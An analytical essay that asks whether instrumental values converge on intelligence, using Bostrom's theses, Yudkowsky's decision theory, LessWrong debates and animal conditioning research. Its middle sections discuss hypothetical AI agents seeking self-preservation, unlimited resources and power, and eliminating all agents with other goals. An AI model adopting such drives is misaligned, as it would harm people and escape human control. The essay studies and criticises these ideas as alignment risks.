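# Do instrumental values converge on intelligence over an indefinite time horizon?

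## What does it mean for instrumental values to converge on one value?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will pursue many of the same means. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. AISafety.info, an introductory website about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), gives the example that people want different things from life, but many of them try to make money or go to college because money and education help with almost anything.

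Some writers go further and argue that the values a mind learns begin as means to something else, that the more general means outlast the narrower ones, and that with enough time the most general means, which they usually take to be intelligence or curiosity, displaces every other value. Minds that started with different aims would then end up wanting the same thing, as well as using the same means. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what "converge" means, because the word covers at least four claims that require different evidence.

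### Ends, means and learned values

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes a woman who wants chocolate. She puts her car keys in her pocket because she needs them to drive to a supermarket a mile away that stocks it. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, so she takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza.

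The chocolate is a final value, meaning that she values it for its own sake. (Other writers say "terminal" or "intrinsic" value.) The keys, the car and the drive are instrumental values, which she values only because they help bring about something else she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised 2025) explains that if one thing gets its goodness from a second, and the second from a third, the chain must end in something that is good without getting its goodness from anything else.

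Someone values a thing only as a means if they would stop wanting it once it no longer served their end. In an example from AISafety.info, a donor who gives money to improve people's well-being would stop giving if they learned that the money made nobody better off.

Yudkowsky shows why the test works by writing out an idealised decision-maker in which means and ends are different data types, like two kinds of number in a programming language that never converts one into the other. It has four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome under each action. Only outcomes have utility. Actions have *expected* utility, the sum over all outcomes of the utility of the outcome times its probability given the action:

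EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

In his example, a decision-maker must choose whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she doesn't. These are also the expected utilities of the two choices, so the decision-maker gives her the drug. Penicillin does not appear in the utility function. If the decision-maker came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, giving it would immediately lose its value, but the sister's survival would still have utility 1.

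Similarly, in the chocolate example, suppose that having chocolate is worth 1, going without is worth 0, and the drive has a 90% chance of success. Driving then has an expected utility of 0.9. After the earthquake, the probability of success is 0, so the expected utility of driving is also 0, even though the woman likes chocolate as much as before.

This bare form doesn't represent the keys separately. They appear once the system represents the steps between an action and its outcome. Having the keys lets someone use the car for any errand, so it saves effort to plan first how to get the keys and then how to do the rest. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a computational shortcut of this sort, which a sensible planner drops wherever it fails. For example, someone who needs to get into her car doesn't rip the door off with a steam shovel, even though that would also get her in.

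A conditioned value is one that a creature acquires by learning, because the thing it now values regularly came before something it already valued. After a hundred trips, the jingle of the keys may have become pleasant in itself. That pleasure may continue after the chocolate is gone, and while it lasts the keys work like a small final value. Conditioned values cannot arise in Yudkowsky's ideal system, because no amount of repetition turns a probability into a utility. But he concedes that the human brain does not keep the two types properly separate, so "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief, even though the first is about a means. The argument for convergence on intelligence needs minds that mix the two in this way, so it does not apply to a planner that recomputes the value of every means from scratch.

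### How far ahead an agent looks

General-purpose means tend to require a sacrifice now for a benefit later, which is why the argument involves an agent's time horizon, or how far ahead it considers consequences. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, gives the example of a dog that will turn and run when called for a reward moments away, but plausibly does nothing for a reward months away, whereas people work hard now for a holiday next year.

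They also distinguish indefinite horizons from infinite ones, which are easily confused in ordinary speech. An agent with an *indefinite* horizon looks ahead a finite number of steps that is not set in advance, like a robot that must reach a room but cannot tell how many steps the journey will take. An agent with an *infinite* horizon plans to go on forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot upright. The difference matters here because the robot going to the room does not plan for anything after it arrives, so it has no reason to acquire means for later use. However long the task, general means become attractive only if the agent cares about what comes after it.

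Much of the mathematics discounts later rewards gradually instead of using a cut-off. A reward is a signal that scores outcomes, which an agent learns from or tries to maximise. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 0.5, each step halves that weight, so a reward of 2 one step later counts the same as a reward of 1 now. An agent with a smaller γ takes the 1, and an agent with a larger γ waits for the 2. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simple fork where the agent's choice also switches at γ = 0.5, and another where the agent goes left when γ is very small, right when it is middling, and left again when it is very large. Within each fork, the rewards stay the same as γ changes, so taking a longer view can change what an agent does without pushing its conduct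 steadily in one direction.

### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the two theses that nearly everyone in this debate now draws on. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is close to its usual sense here, the ability to achieve goals across many environments.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A superintelligent machine could, for example, have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it doesn't mean it would be easy to give a real machine any goal we like.

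Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Intelligence falls under cognitive enhancement and is included only as a means. Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek cognitive enhancement that does nothing for its goals. He gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

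Both theses take an agent's final values as given. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals can be combined with which levels of intelligence, and the instrumental convergence thesis is about which means serve those goals. Bostrom allows that intelligence and goals can change. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and an agent might rewrite its final goals to make a promise credible or to save storage, though it would ordinarily have reason to protect them. But he doesn't describe a means gradually replacing the end it served, so instrumental convergence doesn't support the claim that this happens. If anything, the two theses together describe agents that behave alike but keep different final values.

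### Four readings of "converge"

The claims that go under the name of convergence are these:

- Agents with different final values act alike, because the same means serve them all. This is the behavioural reading, and it is Bostrom's.
- Inside a single mind, a means becomes an end, and the most general means eventually crowds out the rest. This is the psychological reading.
- Competition removes minds that treat the means as a mere means and leaves those that prize it for its own sake. This is the selection reading.
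- Minds ought to prize the means for its own sake, whether or not they do. This is the normative reading.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), states the difference between the behavioural and psychological readings precisely. Let U be an agent's utility function and X a class of strategies, such as "gather more resources". The behavioural reading says that, for most choices of U, the plan that maximises expected U falls inside X. The psychological reading says that U splits into a term for X plus a term for everything else, which the behavioural reading does not require. Arbital gives the example of airline passengers, who all bought tickets. It would be silly to infer that they have a drive to buy tickets and would buy another with no journey planned.

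The behavioural reading can be true when the other three are false. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, observes that drivers have many destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel at some point. If three drivers bound for a hospital, a beach and a wedding stop at the same pump, their behaviour has converged, but none of them has come to love petrol. The first driver will not go back for more after reaching the hospital. No competitive process is weeding out drivers who are indifferent to petrol, and a driver who hoarded it would probably arrive late. Nor would anyone say that the three drivers ought to value petrol for its own sake.

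The same logic applies to intelligence as to petrol. A machine that calculates pi and a machine that makes paperclips may both try to improve their reasoning, each for the sake of its own goal. A defender of the bolder idea can reply that intelligence is unlike petrol, since it helps with every journey and even with choosing where to go. That may be right, but it is a further premise about intelligence, and the fact that different machines all seek intelligence doesn't establish it.

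### Which evidence bears on which reading

Theorems about optimal plans, and observations of agents behaving similarly, bear on the behavioural reading. Even on that reading, showing that a means is useful doesn't show that agents will pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) divides Bostrom's thesis into *Goal Realization*, the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and *Goal Pursuit*, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those means. He accepts that money would serve many of his own goals, but says he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several final values will often not pursue a useful means. According to Arbital, a means must also be better than the alternatives. Paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco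 makes little sense if a $400 flight would also get you there.

Power is the means that has received the most attention. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that agents converge on power, but he doubts how useful it is for prediction, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they confer without some knowledge of its final goals. He concludes that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

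For the psychological reading, the relevant evidence is about learning, specifically whether creatures or programs keep pursuing a means after it stops serving its original end. Some do. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys and that also learned the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. He doubts that this would happen in systems with much broader training, and reports that GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, readily explained why hoarding keys would be a mistake. But what a model can explain is weak evidence about what it would pursue. The experiment shows that a means can become an end, but because a key is such a narrow means, it provides no evidence that values converge on the most general one.

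The selection reading calls for evidence about populations, and evolution is the obvious place to look. Natural selection has in effect a single criterion, fitness, but according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) it built that criterion into organisms through an immense variety of separate stand-ins spread throughout the body, with no central "value" module. These drives conflict, so organisms rely on trade-offs, compromises and sometimes chance. Arbital treats human curiosity as a case where selection turned a generally useful strategy, gathering information, into a drive that people have independently of any use for what they find out. This supports the selection reading, since a means became an end across generations, but curiosity joined hunger, fear and affection without replacing any of them. It is much less clear how far this carries over to competition among designed minds,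 which need not inherit anything like an animal's drives.

The normative reading needs ethical argument, because facts about what agents do, learn or inherit cannot settle it by themselves. The vocabulary of that argument can mislead. Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against conflating the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, because treating a thing as an end does not show that it is good in itself. Philosophers have thought that goods of the mind are worth having for their own sake. A well-known list by William Frankena, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes knowledge, understanding and wisdom, along with friendship, beauty, freedom and many other things, but not skill at achieving goals. If that skill is valuable only because it is useful, then its value derives from whatever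 it is useful for, and no amount of usefulness will make it an end.

Conversely, the normative reading could be true while the psychological reading is false. Even if there were a sound argument that every mind ought to value intelligence for its own sake, a very intelligent mind might never be moved by it, because on Bostrom's account an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality and still lack whatever faculty it takes to appreciate such an argument.

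## How does the argument run from conditioned values to intelligence?

*Human motivation* (2012), an essay on a blog called Meta-evolution, gives the fullest statement of the psychological reading, in which a means becomes an end within one mind. The essay tries to explain where human motives come from and how they change over a lifetime, and concludes that curiosity should eventually displace every other motive. It contains no experiments or mathematics, but it proposes a mechanism for most of its steps, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

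### Three sources of value

The author sorts motives by how a mind acquires them. Instincts come from evolution, which favours those that help to spread themselves, and they then change with use during life. Conditioned values, like the pleasure in the jingle of the car keys, come from experience. Curiosity leads a mind to look for predictive patterns, even among things it does not yet value. People inherit the capacity for conditioning and for curiosity, but the values they acquire through them are fairly short-lived.

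The author's account of the instincts relies on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who catalogued seven innate drives: rage, fear, lust, care, grief, play and seeking. His list leaves out more basic needs such as hunger and sleep. Seeking is unusual because it has no particular object, and the author identifies it with curiosity. Panksepp traced it mainly to brain regions that use dopamine, a chemical messenger, but the author believes that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, has taken over this function in mammals, especially in humans.

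This matters because the essay assigns each source of value to its own part of the brain. Instincts belong mainly to the brainstem and hypothalamus, conditioning begins in the basal ganglia and limbic system, and curiosity belongs to the neocortex. The author admits a vague resemblance to the "triune brain", an older model of the brain as three layers that evolved one after another. The essay cites some reading on the subject but presents no evidence that these regions acquire values in three different ways, or that the neocortex took over seeking. If Panksepp is right, curiosity is an old drive like fear and lust, and its location is no reason to expect it to override them.

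Maslow's hierarchy of needs also ranks motives from basic to elevated, with self-actualisation, the drive to excel in a chosen field, at the top. Maslow treats the higher needs as innate but latent at first. *Human motivation* argues that nobody can be born with a drive to excel in a modern profession, so the drive must come from conditioning. This conclusion doesn't follow, because an innate desire for mastery or status could attach itself to whatever professions a society has, even though people have to learn about those professions.

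### The premises

Put in order, the argument is as follows. The label after each premise gives the kind of claim it makes.

1. Evolution equips animals with instincts, which supply their first values. (Brains)
2. Conditioning gives value to whatever regularly comes before something already valued. (Brains)
3. The neocortex has its own drive to find predictive patterns, whether or not they have a known use. (Brains)
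4. Conditioned values inhibit one another and the instincts, and can displace both. (Selection among values)
5. A means that serves many values draws support from all of them, so general means tend to displace narrow ones. (Selection among values)
6. Attachments to one's body, group and species weaken as circumstances change, until the only drives people still share are self-improvement and curiosity. (Selection among values)
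7. Cognition is the only tool that helps with everything, and curiosity drives cognition, so curiosity absorbs self-improvement. (Selection among values)
8. A mind that reflects deeply enough recognises that cognition is a better instrument than conditioning, and comes to value it accordingly. (Reflection)

The conclusion is that curiosity displaces all other motives, provided that nothing cuts the process short.

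### How general means displace narrow ones

The claim about conditioning is the most conventional part of the argument. Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, lists conditioned reinforcement among the mechanisms that researchers have studied as sources of human values. But he also says that people learn by imitating others, which tends to preserve a group's existing values and so slow change.

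According to *Human motivation*, higher animals need their values to drift because the behaviour that leads to successful reproduction changes too fast for genes to keep up, and is too complex for them to specify. Planning speeds up the drift. A creature without foresight has to experience the connection between a means and a reward before it comes to value the means, but a student can come to value a qualification because she predicts that it will get her a job. This explains why evolution might produce creatures that learn new values, but not why those values should drift in any particular direction.

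The direction is supposed to come from competition. The author treats the values in one mind rather like a population, in which some grow at the expense of others. Safron (2019), in *Multilevel Evolutionary Developmental Optimization (MEDO)*, similarly regards preferences as selective pressures that compete and cooperate. The essay adds that general means have an advantage in this competition because a wider range of values benefits from them and conditions them.

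For example, suppose one woman keeps a car only to visit a friend, while another also uses hers for work, shopping and holidays. If the friend moves away, the first woman's attachment to her car loses its only support, while the second woman's loses one of four. Over many such changes, attachments with many supports would tend to outlast those with only one.

This account is plausible when other things are equal, but they often aren't. The strength of a conditioned value presumably also depends on how large the reward is and how soon it follows, so a narrow means with a large, immediate reward could be valued more than a general one whose rewards are small and late. Curiosity seems especially vulnerable to this, since the author says its rewards come later and are less obvious than those of other motives.

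The essay presents human development as a series of these replacements. The first general tool is the body, which a small child uses to control the sensations that trigger its instincts. The child comes to identify with its body, and childish impulsiveness gives way to adolescent self-centredness. The next tool is other people. At first the child needs its mother almost as much as its body, and its attachment to her then extends to family, peers and mates, the tribe, the nation and humanity.

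Empathy is partly innate. The author suggests that evolution favoured sympathy for people who resemble us because resemblance is a sign of shared genes, and helping those people helps the genes spread. But people compare others with their image of themselves, which changes radically as they grow up. As their sympathies widen, the customs, diet and clothing that distinguished their tribe matter less to them. The author concedes that the universal values that replace these are "pretty hard to define".

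*Human motivation* cites masochism, anorexia, suicidal thoughts and religious fanaticism to show that acquired values can override basic drives, and adds that birth rates fall in the wealthiest and most educated groups. Some of these cases suggest that an acquired value can override an instinct, but the values that prevail are mostly not means to many different ends. Starving oneself helps with almost nothing else, and fanaticism rules out many more projects than it helps. The examples therefore support the claim that values displace one another, but count against the claim that the more general value tends to win.

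### From shared motives to a dominant one

Once attachment has spread to all of humanity, the author expects it to weaken. Respect for freedom and cultural diversity makes it harder for people to identify with one another, and automation and formal rules reduce the role of empathy in economic life. People still have similar bodies and similar childhoods, but the author expects life extension and "mind expansion" to remove those similarities. Self-improvement and curiosity would then be the only drives people share. Curiosity should then absorb self-improvement, because curiosity drives cognition, which the author calls "the only universally instrumental tool".

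Even if all of this happened, it would show only which motives everyone shared, and a shared motive may be weak. If a thousand people each loved a different art form and were all mildly curious, curiosity would be the only one of these motives they had in common, but it would play a minor part in each of their lives.

The premise about reflection is meant to close this gap. Conditioning started from instincts and then displaced them. The author argues by analogy that people who think hard enough about their own motives should recognise that cognition is a better instrument than conditioning, and that this recognition should itself condition them to value cognition more. In the brain, the frontal cortex would gain effective control of areas involved in reward and emotion, such as the amygdala. Curiosity would then displace all other motives, which the author says "already happened for the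 best scientists".

The author names no such scientists and offers no measure of their motives. A physicist can be intensely curious and still love her children, hope for a prize and want to eat. The author also gives no evidence that the frontal cortex takes control in this way, and only describes what the brain would look like if the conclusion were true.

The wording also shifts from "should" to "will". At first, cognition "should be recognized" as the better instrument, which could be advice or a prediction. A few paragraphs later, it "will displace conditioning". But recognising that something is the best instrument doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to want it for its own sake. It is a reason to use it more, so Yudkowsky's idealised planner would just think harder about how to get chocolate.

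A general means is supposed to last because many other values support it, but the author also expects it to displace those values, which would remove its support. The author can reply that curiosity is an intrinsic drive of the neocortex, which conditioning strengthens or weakens but does not create, so it would survive the loss of the others. But then curiosity was an end from the beginning, and its usefulness to other values made it stronger rather than turning it from a means into an end. Whether it would keep that extra strength without the other values depends on whether conditioned values outlast their sources, which experiments on learning would have to settle.

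### Why the argument needs an indefinite horizon

The author admits that the eventual dominance of higher motives "seems quite implausible" when one looks around. *Human motivation* gives several reasons:

- Mass media appeal to instinct and to the crudest forms of curiosity, and constant exposure shortens people's attention spans.
- Wealth satisfies the lower motives easily, starting with fast food and children's entertainment, so people have less need to acquire new means.
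- Most of the widening of identity is over by the end of adolescence, when the brain becomes less plastic.
- Work, dating and family life put people under stress and leave less room for purely intellectual interests.
- Raising children and holding a fixed social role stabilise a person's values. Parents who teach a value tend to come to believe in it themselves.
- Ageing impairs communication with the higher levels of the cortex, and health worries crowd out less urgent motives.

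The author also describes a constraint from evolution. Lasting memories depend on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that links memories to places and emotions. The author suggests this is because animals act locally, so a memory was worth storing only if it concerned a place that mattered to them. A mind with that history would find it harder to stay interested in things unrelated to its own life.

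The remark about wealth raises a difficulty that the author doesn't discuss. The essay relies on two ways for curiosity to grow, and they need opposite conditions. Conditioning works when people have unsatisfied wants and must learn how to satisfy them. Free-ranging curiosity, according to the author, does best when specific pressures and temptations are weak, especially in someone's formative years. A comfortable upbringing therefore helps free-ranging curiosity but hinders conditioning. The author says a "proper upbringing" could make self-improvement the main motive, but doesn't explain what that would involve.

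The argument depends on a long horizon in two senses. First, the mind has to look far ahead, or at least respond to very late rewards, because the benefits of curiosity are slow to appear. At first, more urgent motives determine what the mind is curious about. Its curiosity then spreads to neighbouring subjects and may eventually reach questions such as the fate of the universe. Second, the process takes longer than an ordinary human life. Someone whose values mostly settle by the age of 20 will not complete the sequence from instinct through self, family, nation and humanity to pure curiosity.

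The author therefore relies on trends that might remove the limits, including longer education, later and smaller families, more fluid social roles and longer lives. In 2012 the author also thought some form of direct brain stimulation to improve focus on abstract problems would likely be available soon. The essay ends by claiming that these trends have "no end in sight" and should extend the process indefinitely.

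This makes the argument hard to test. The essay gives no rate at which curiosity should gain on other motives, so a defender could always describe a person with ordinary motives as someone who ran out of time. And a process that continues forever doesn't have to reach its endpoint. Suppose that curiosity makes up 10% of someone's motivation, gains 10 percentage points over the next decade, and then gains half as much in each decade as in the one before. It will grow forever but never exceed 30%. Values could also settle into a stable mixture, or change back and forth as circumstances change. An indefinite horizon removes one obstacle to the conclusion, but the argument still needs a reason to think that the drift continues in the same direction all the way.

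### Goal system zero and universal instrumental values

Some years before the essay, two writers proposed that minds should adopt general means as their final values. Richard Hollerith called his proposal "goal system zero", and a writer known as Roko called his "universal instrumental values". Both took part in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, with Yudkowsky, a commenter named Marcello and others. Their proposals concern what minds ought to value, while *Human motivation* mainly predicts what will happen to a mind's values.

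According to a summary that one reader quoted from Hollerith's website, an agent with goal system zero does two things. First, it makes the process that carries out its goals more secure and robust, which would probably mean sending machines away from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and building the capacity for vast computations. Second, it improves its model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. An agent with almost any ambitious long-term goal might do these things first, but in Hollerith's proposal they are the goal.

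The same reader thought that a conscious, self-improving AI would arrive at something like this by itself, because it would realize through introspection that its other goals were arbitrary, much as Buddhist meditators learn to see through their desires. This is close to the premise about reflection in *Human motivation*. Another participant, Tim, replied that an AI could change its goals but wouldn't want to, because the change would normally be a serious loss by the standards of its present goals. He pointed out that people do change their goals, for instance in religious conversions, but he expected this to happen less in more advanced agents.

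Roko proposed that we adopt as final values the things that nearly all agents would pursue as means, such as creativity. He thought this made his morality more objective than one based on particular human preferences. A critic named Carl pointed out that agents with opposed aims do not want each other to succeed. An agent that wants to maximise suffering values power for agents like itself, and an agent that wants to maximise pleasure would rather the first agent had none. Roko answered that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. This answer preserves the claim that the agents want the same kind of thing, but only by ignoring that they want it for different agents.

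Yudkowsky objected that no action is strictly universal, because for any button there is a possible mind whose only wish is not to press it. If we weighted all possible minds in some way, a large majority would probably press certain buttons, such as one that gives free energy. But a mind that only pressed these buttons would keep losing its purposes. Almost every intelligent agent finds travel useful, so on Roko's principle we should value driving around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had overlooked this because he considered only means that humans find appealing.

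He also accused Roko of counting expected utility twice. In the earlier chocolate example, the drive to the supermarket had an expected utility of 0.9. If the woman also assigns that value to the drive itself, the trip's expected utility becomes 1.8, although she will get no more chocolate. After the earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, the trip still has an expected utility of 0.9.

Marcello offered a harsher example than aimless driving. Destroying every agent that might have different goals would seem useful for nearly any goal, so Roko's principle would make it a final value. Another commenter replied that this is rarely a good strategy in nature, because fighting all the other members of one's species takes so many resources. That may well be true of animals with roughly equal rivals, but the resources needed would matter much less to an agent far more powerful than everyone else.

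This is why several participants thought the proposal would lead to unfriendly AI, meaning AI that doesn't protect human beings and what they care about. One called the proposal "a moral system that would destroy us and our values". An AI that sought resources only to cure a disease could stop when it had enough, whereas an AI that valued resources for their own sake would always have a reason to take more. Another participant cited Yudkowsky's earlier remark that when many agents share a subgoal, this "doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers" in any one of them.

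As for objectivity, Yudkowsky granted that the question "How many agents do X?" has a definite answer once we fix how to weight the agents and what counts as X. The question of how much health there is in a region also has a definite answer, if we define health precisely. Neither answer will motivate a mind that doesn't already care about the question. A machine that only wants paperclips could agree that most agents find travel useful and see no reason to change what it wants.

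Roko said during the discussion that he wouldn't use his ideas to write the goals of a powerful AI, and would rather encode the values people already have. He was interested in the ideas as a way to formalise transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to enhance human beings. After long thought, he concluded that the criticism was largely right, because a preference for universal values is itself a preference that someone could reject. He still thought the exercise was useful because it made explicit a theme in transhumanist thought that he called "techno-worship".

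The objection to aimless driving is much less damaging to *Human motivation* as a prediction, because people can go on valuing a means after it has lost its purpose, even if this is a mistake by the standards of their original goals. But Yudkowsky's suspicion about how Roko chose his examples applies to the essay too. Hollerith's list begins with security and adds knowledge, Roko suggested creativity, and the essay settles on curiosity. The essay's own test is how many other values a means serves. Security does at least as well as curiosity on that test, because a destroyed agent cannot pursue any of its values.

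## Do learned means become ends, and do the most general ones last?

The argument for convergence on curiosity works only if learning turns means into ends and makes general means outlast narrow ones. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether means become ends, but far fewer on whether generality helps a means to last.

Conditioned values come from a kind of learning called conditioned reinforcement. Rigoli (2026) describes the standard experiment in *On the origin of the reward function*. Experimenters repeatedly show rats a visual cue, such as a light, and then feed them. Later they give the rats a lever that switches on the light but delivers no food. The rats press it again and again, although the light meant nothing to them at the start.

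### How a means acquires value

Computer scientists model this kind of learning with the temporal-difference rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

s is the learner's current situation and s′ is the next one. V(s) is the learner's estimate of future reward from s onwards, r is any reward received on the way to s′, and γ is the discount factor. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that gap the learner closes with each update.

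Suppose a light comes one step before food worth 10, and γ is 0.9. No reward arrives with the light, so its value should be 0.9 × 10 = 9. If α is 0.5, the learner's estimate rises from 0 to 4.5, then to 6.75, then to about 7.9, and so on towards 9. If a tone regularly comes before the light, the tone's value rises towards 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An older rule, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, has the same form without the term γV(s′), so it cannot explain how one cue passes value to another. With that term, value can pass back along a chain of any length, from the chocolate to the car and then to the keys.

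The value falls by 10% with each step back, so a cue ten steps before the food would be worth only about 3.5. With γ at 0.99, it would be worth about 9. A far-sighted learner therefore values remote means almost as much as near ones, which is one reason the argument depends on a long time horizon.

If the food stops coming, the light's value falls from 9 to 4.5 and then to 2.25. Psychologists call this extinction. The tone's value falls later, because the learner lowers it only after learning that the light is worth less. After two trials without food, the tone is still worth about 6.1. Remote means can keep more of their value than nearer ones for a while, but the values of both approach zero.

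In this rule V is a forecast of reward, not an end. The light would become an end only if it started contributing to r. Suppose that seeing the light has become worth 2 in itself. While the food keeps coming, the light's value is 11. When the food stops, it falls to 6.5, then 4.25, and eventually settles at 2. If the light had no worth of its own, its value would keep falling toward zero. Soon after the food stops, though, the two cases look much the same from outside, which makes many of the experiments hard to interpret.

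### What generality adds

The earlier example of two women and their cars suggested that a general means lasts because it serves several ends, and we can use the rule to quantify this. Suppose one tool serves five ends that each contribute 2 to its value, and another serves a single end worth 10. If each tool loses one end, the general tool keeps 8 of its 10 and the single-purpose tool keeps nothing. The general tool is more durable, but it isn't an end in itself, because its value would also fall to zero if all five ends disappeared.

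Even durability is only a limited advantage. Suppose that every end has a 20% chance of disappearing over the next ten years. The single-purpose tool will probably keep all its value but might lose everything, so its expected value falls from 10 to 8. The general tool will lose one of its five ends on average, so its expected value also falls to 8. Generality makes a total loss unlikely but doesn't reduce the average loss. For the general tool to become relatively more valuable over time, it has to become useful for new ends as old ones disappear, and reasoning is probably easier to apply to new ends than a car is.

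The behaviourist B. F. Skinner conjectured in 1953 that pairing a stimulus with several kinds of reward makes it more valuable than pairing it with one. He called these stimuli generalised reinforcers, and gave examples such as money, praise and good marks at school. *Human motivation* assumes something very similar about general means. But according to Rigoli, experiments have given the idea modest support at best, and nobody has definitively shown that generalised reinforcers have special properties. Tokens work as rewards for animals even when the actions that earn them never lead to food, but that shows only ordinary conditioned reinforcement.

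Rigoli (2021) had earlier proposed, in *The psychology of ultimate values*, that generality matters in a different way. People adopt as an end whatever goal brings reward in the widest variety of settings, even if the reward is always of the same kind. In his example, Alexander the Great considers devoting his life to conquest, philosophy or luxury. On the battlefield, pursuing conquest means charging, which has a 0.9 probability of bringing reward, while pursuing philosophy or luxury means fleeing, which has a probability of 0.2. In the palace, the probabilities are 0.6 for luxury and 0.4 for each of the others. In the public square, they are 0.9 for conquest, 0.5 for philosophy and 0.3 for luxury. If Alexander spent equal time in the three places, conquest would be rewarding about 73% of the time, and philosophy and luxury about 37% each. He therefore chooses conquest and then pursues it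 for its own sake, even in the palace, where luxury is more likely to bring reward.

If this theory is right, a means can become an end because it is general, which is more than Skinner claimed. But the theory doesn't favour intelligence. In the example, Alexander chooses conquest because of how he lives, and someone who spent more time in the public square among people who admired argument might well choose philosophy. Rigoli designed the theory partly to explain why people's ultimate values differ so much. In his later review, he says that nobody has tested the idea systematically. He adds that experiments on conditioned reinforcement use concrete things like lights and tones, and that it isn't clear how an abstraction such as "respecting tradition" could acquire value in the same way. The same doubt applies to intelligence, which is at least as abstract.

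### What animals do when the reward loses its value

A rat that presses a lever to see a light may value the light, or it may expect food to follow. Experimenters can separate these explanations by devaluing the food, or making the rat stop wanting it. In a 2005 experiment that Rigoli treats as central, Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a cue predicted sugar solution, then gave them more of the solution with lithium chloride, which made them ill. If the rats had wanted the cue only because it meant sugar, they should have lost interest in it, but they kept pressing the lever for it. Burke and colleagues later supported the finding.

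Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. The rats had certainly stopped treating it purely as a way to get sugar, but an outdated prediction of reward could produce the same behaviour. The cue had a high stored value from when sugar was good, and the rats had learned that sugar was now bad without learning anything new about the cue. Distinguishing the two explanations would require repeatedly showing rats the cue until its value stopped falling, then checking whether that value was still above zero.

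The evidence on extinction suggests that a learned means often loses most of its value when the original reward stops following it. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually stop motivating animals that keep meeting them without that reward. The loss may not be permanent, because an extinguished response to a cue can return when the animal meets the cue in a different cage, or after some time has passed. The old association apparently survives. But the evidence for this recovery comes from experiments on reflex-like responses such as salivation, and researchers have yet to establish whether animals will also work for the cue again.

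A 1980 study by Rescorla indicates that remote means lose their value more slowly. He taught animals that a visual cue meant food, then that a tone meant the visual cue. After he devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. Apparently, they could look one step ahead from the visual cue to the unwanted food, but relied on a stored value for the tone. This study also tested reflex-like responses, and nobody has yet repeated it with animals that have to work for the tone.

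Balleine found a similar pattern in 1992 when he trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. When he tested both groups without food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing did deliver food, the full rats gave up after a few trials. They had to experience the food while full to learn that it was no longer worth the effort, a process psychologists call incentive learning.

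*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, describes an experiment in which rats had to press a lever, then walk to a food tray and push open a flap. Rats that had trained while hungry pressed the lever eagerly when full, but then didn't open the flap. Pressing the lever depended on their past experience, while opening the flap, the step closest to the food, depended on their present appetite.

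The essay also describes a later experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know sugar water was better for thirst. Another group, which had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training, strongly preferred the lever.

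Under some conditions, animals don't need such experience. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a small stick came out of the wall just before a device squirted extremely salty water into their mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the stick. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that create a craving for salt. Almost at once the rats ran to the stick and gnawed it, although they had never been short of salt. One explanation in the essay is that the salt water arrived the moment the stick withdrew, whereas the lever came several actions before the food.

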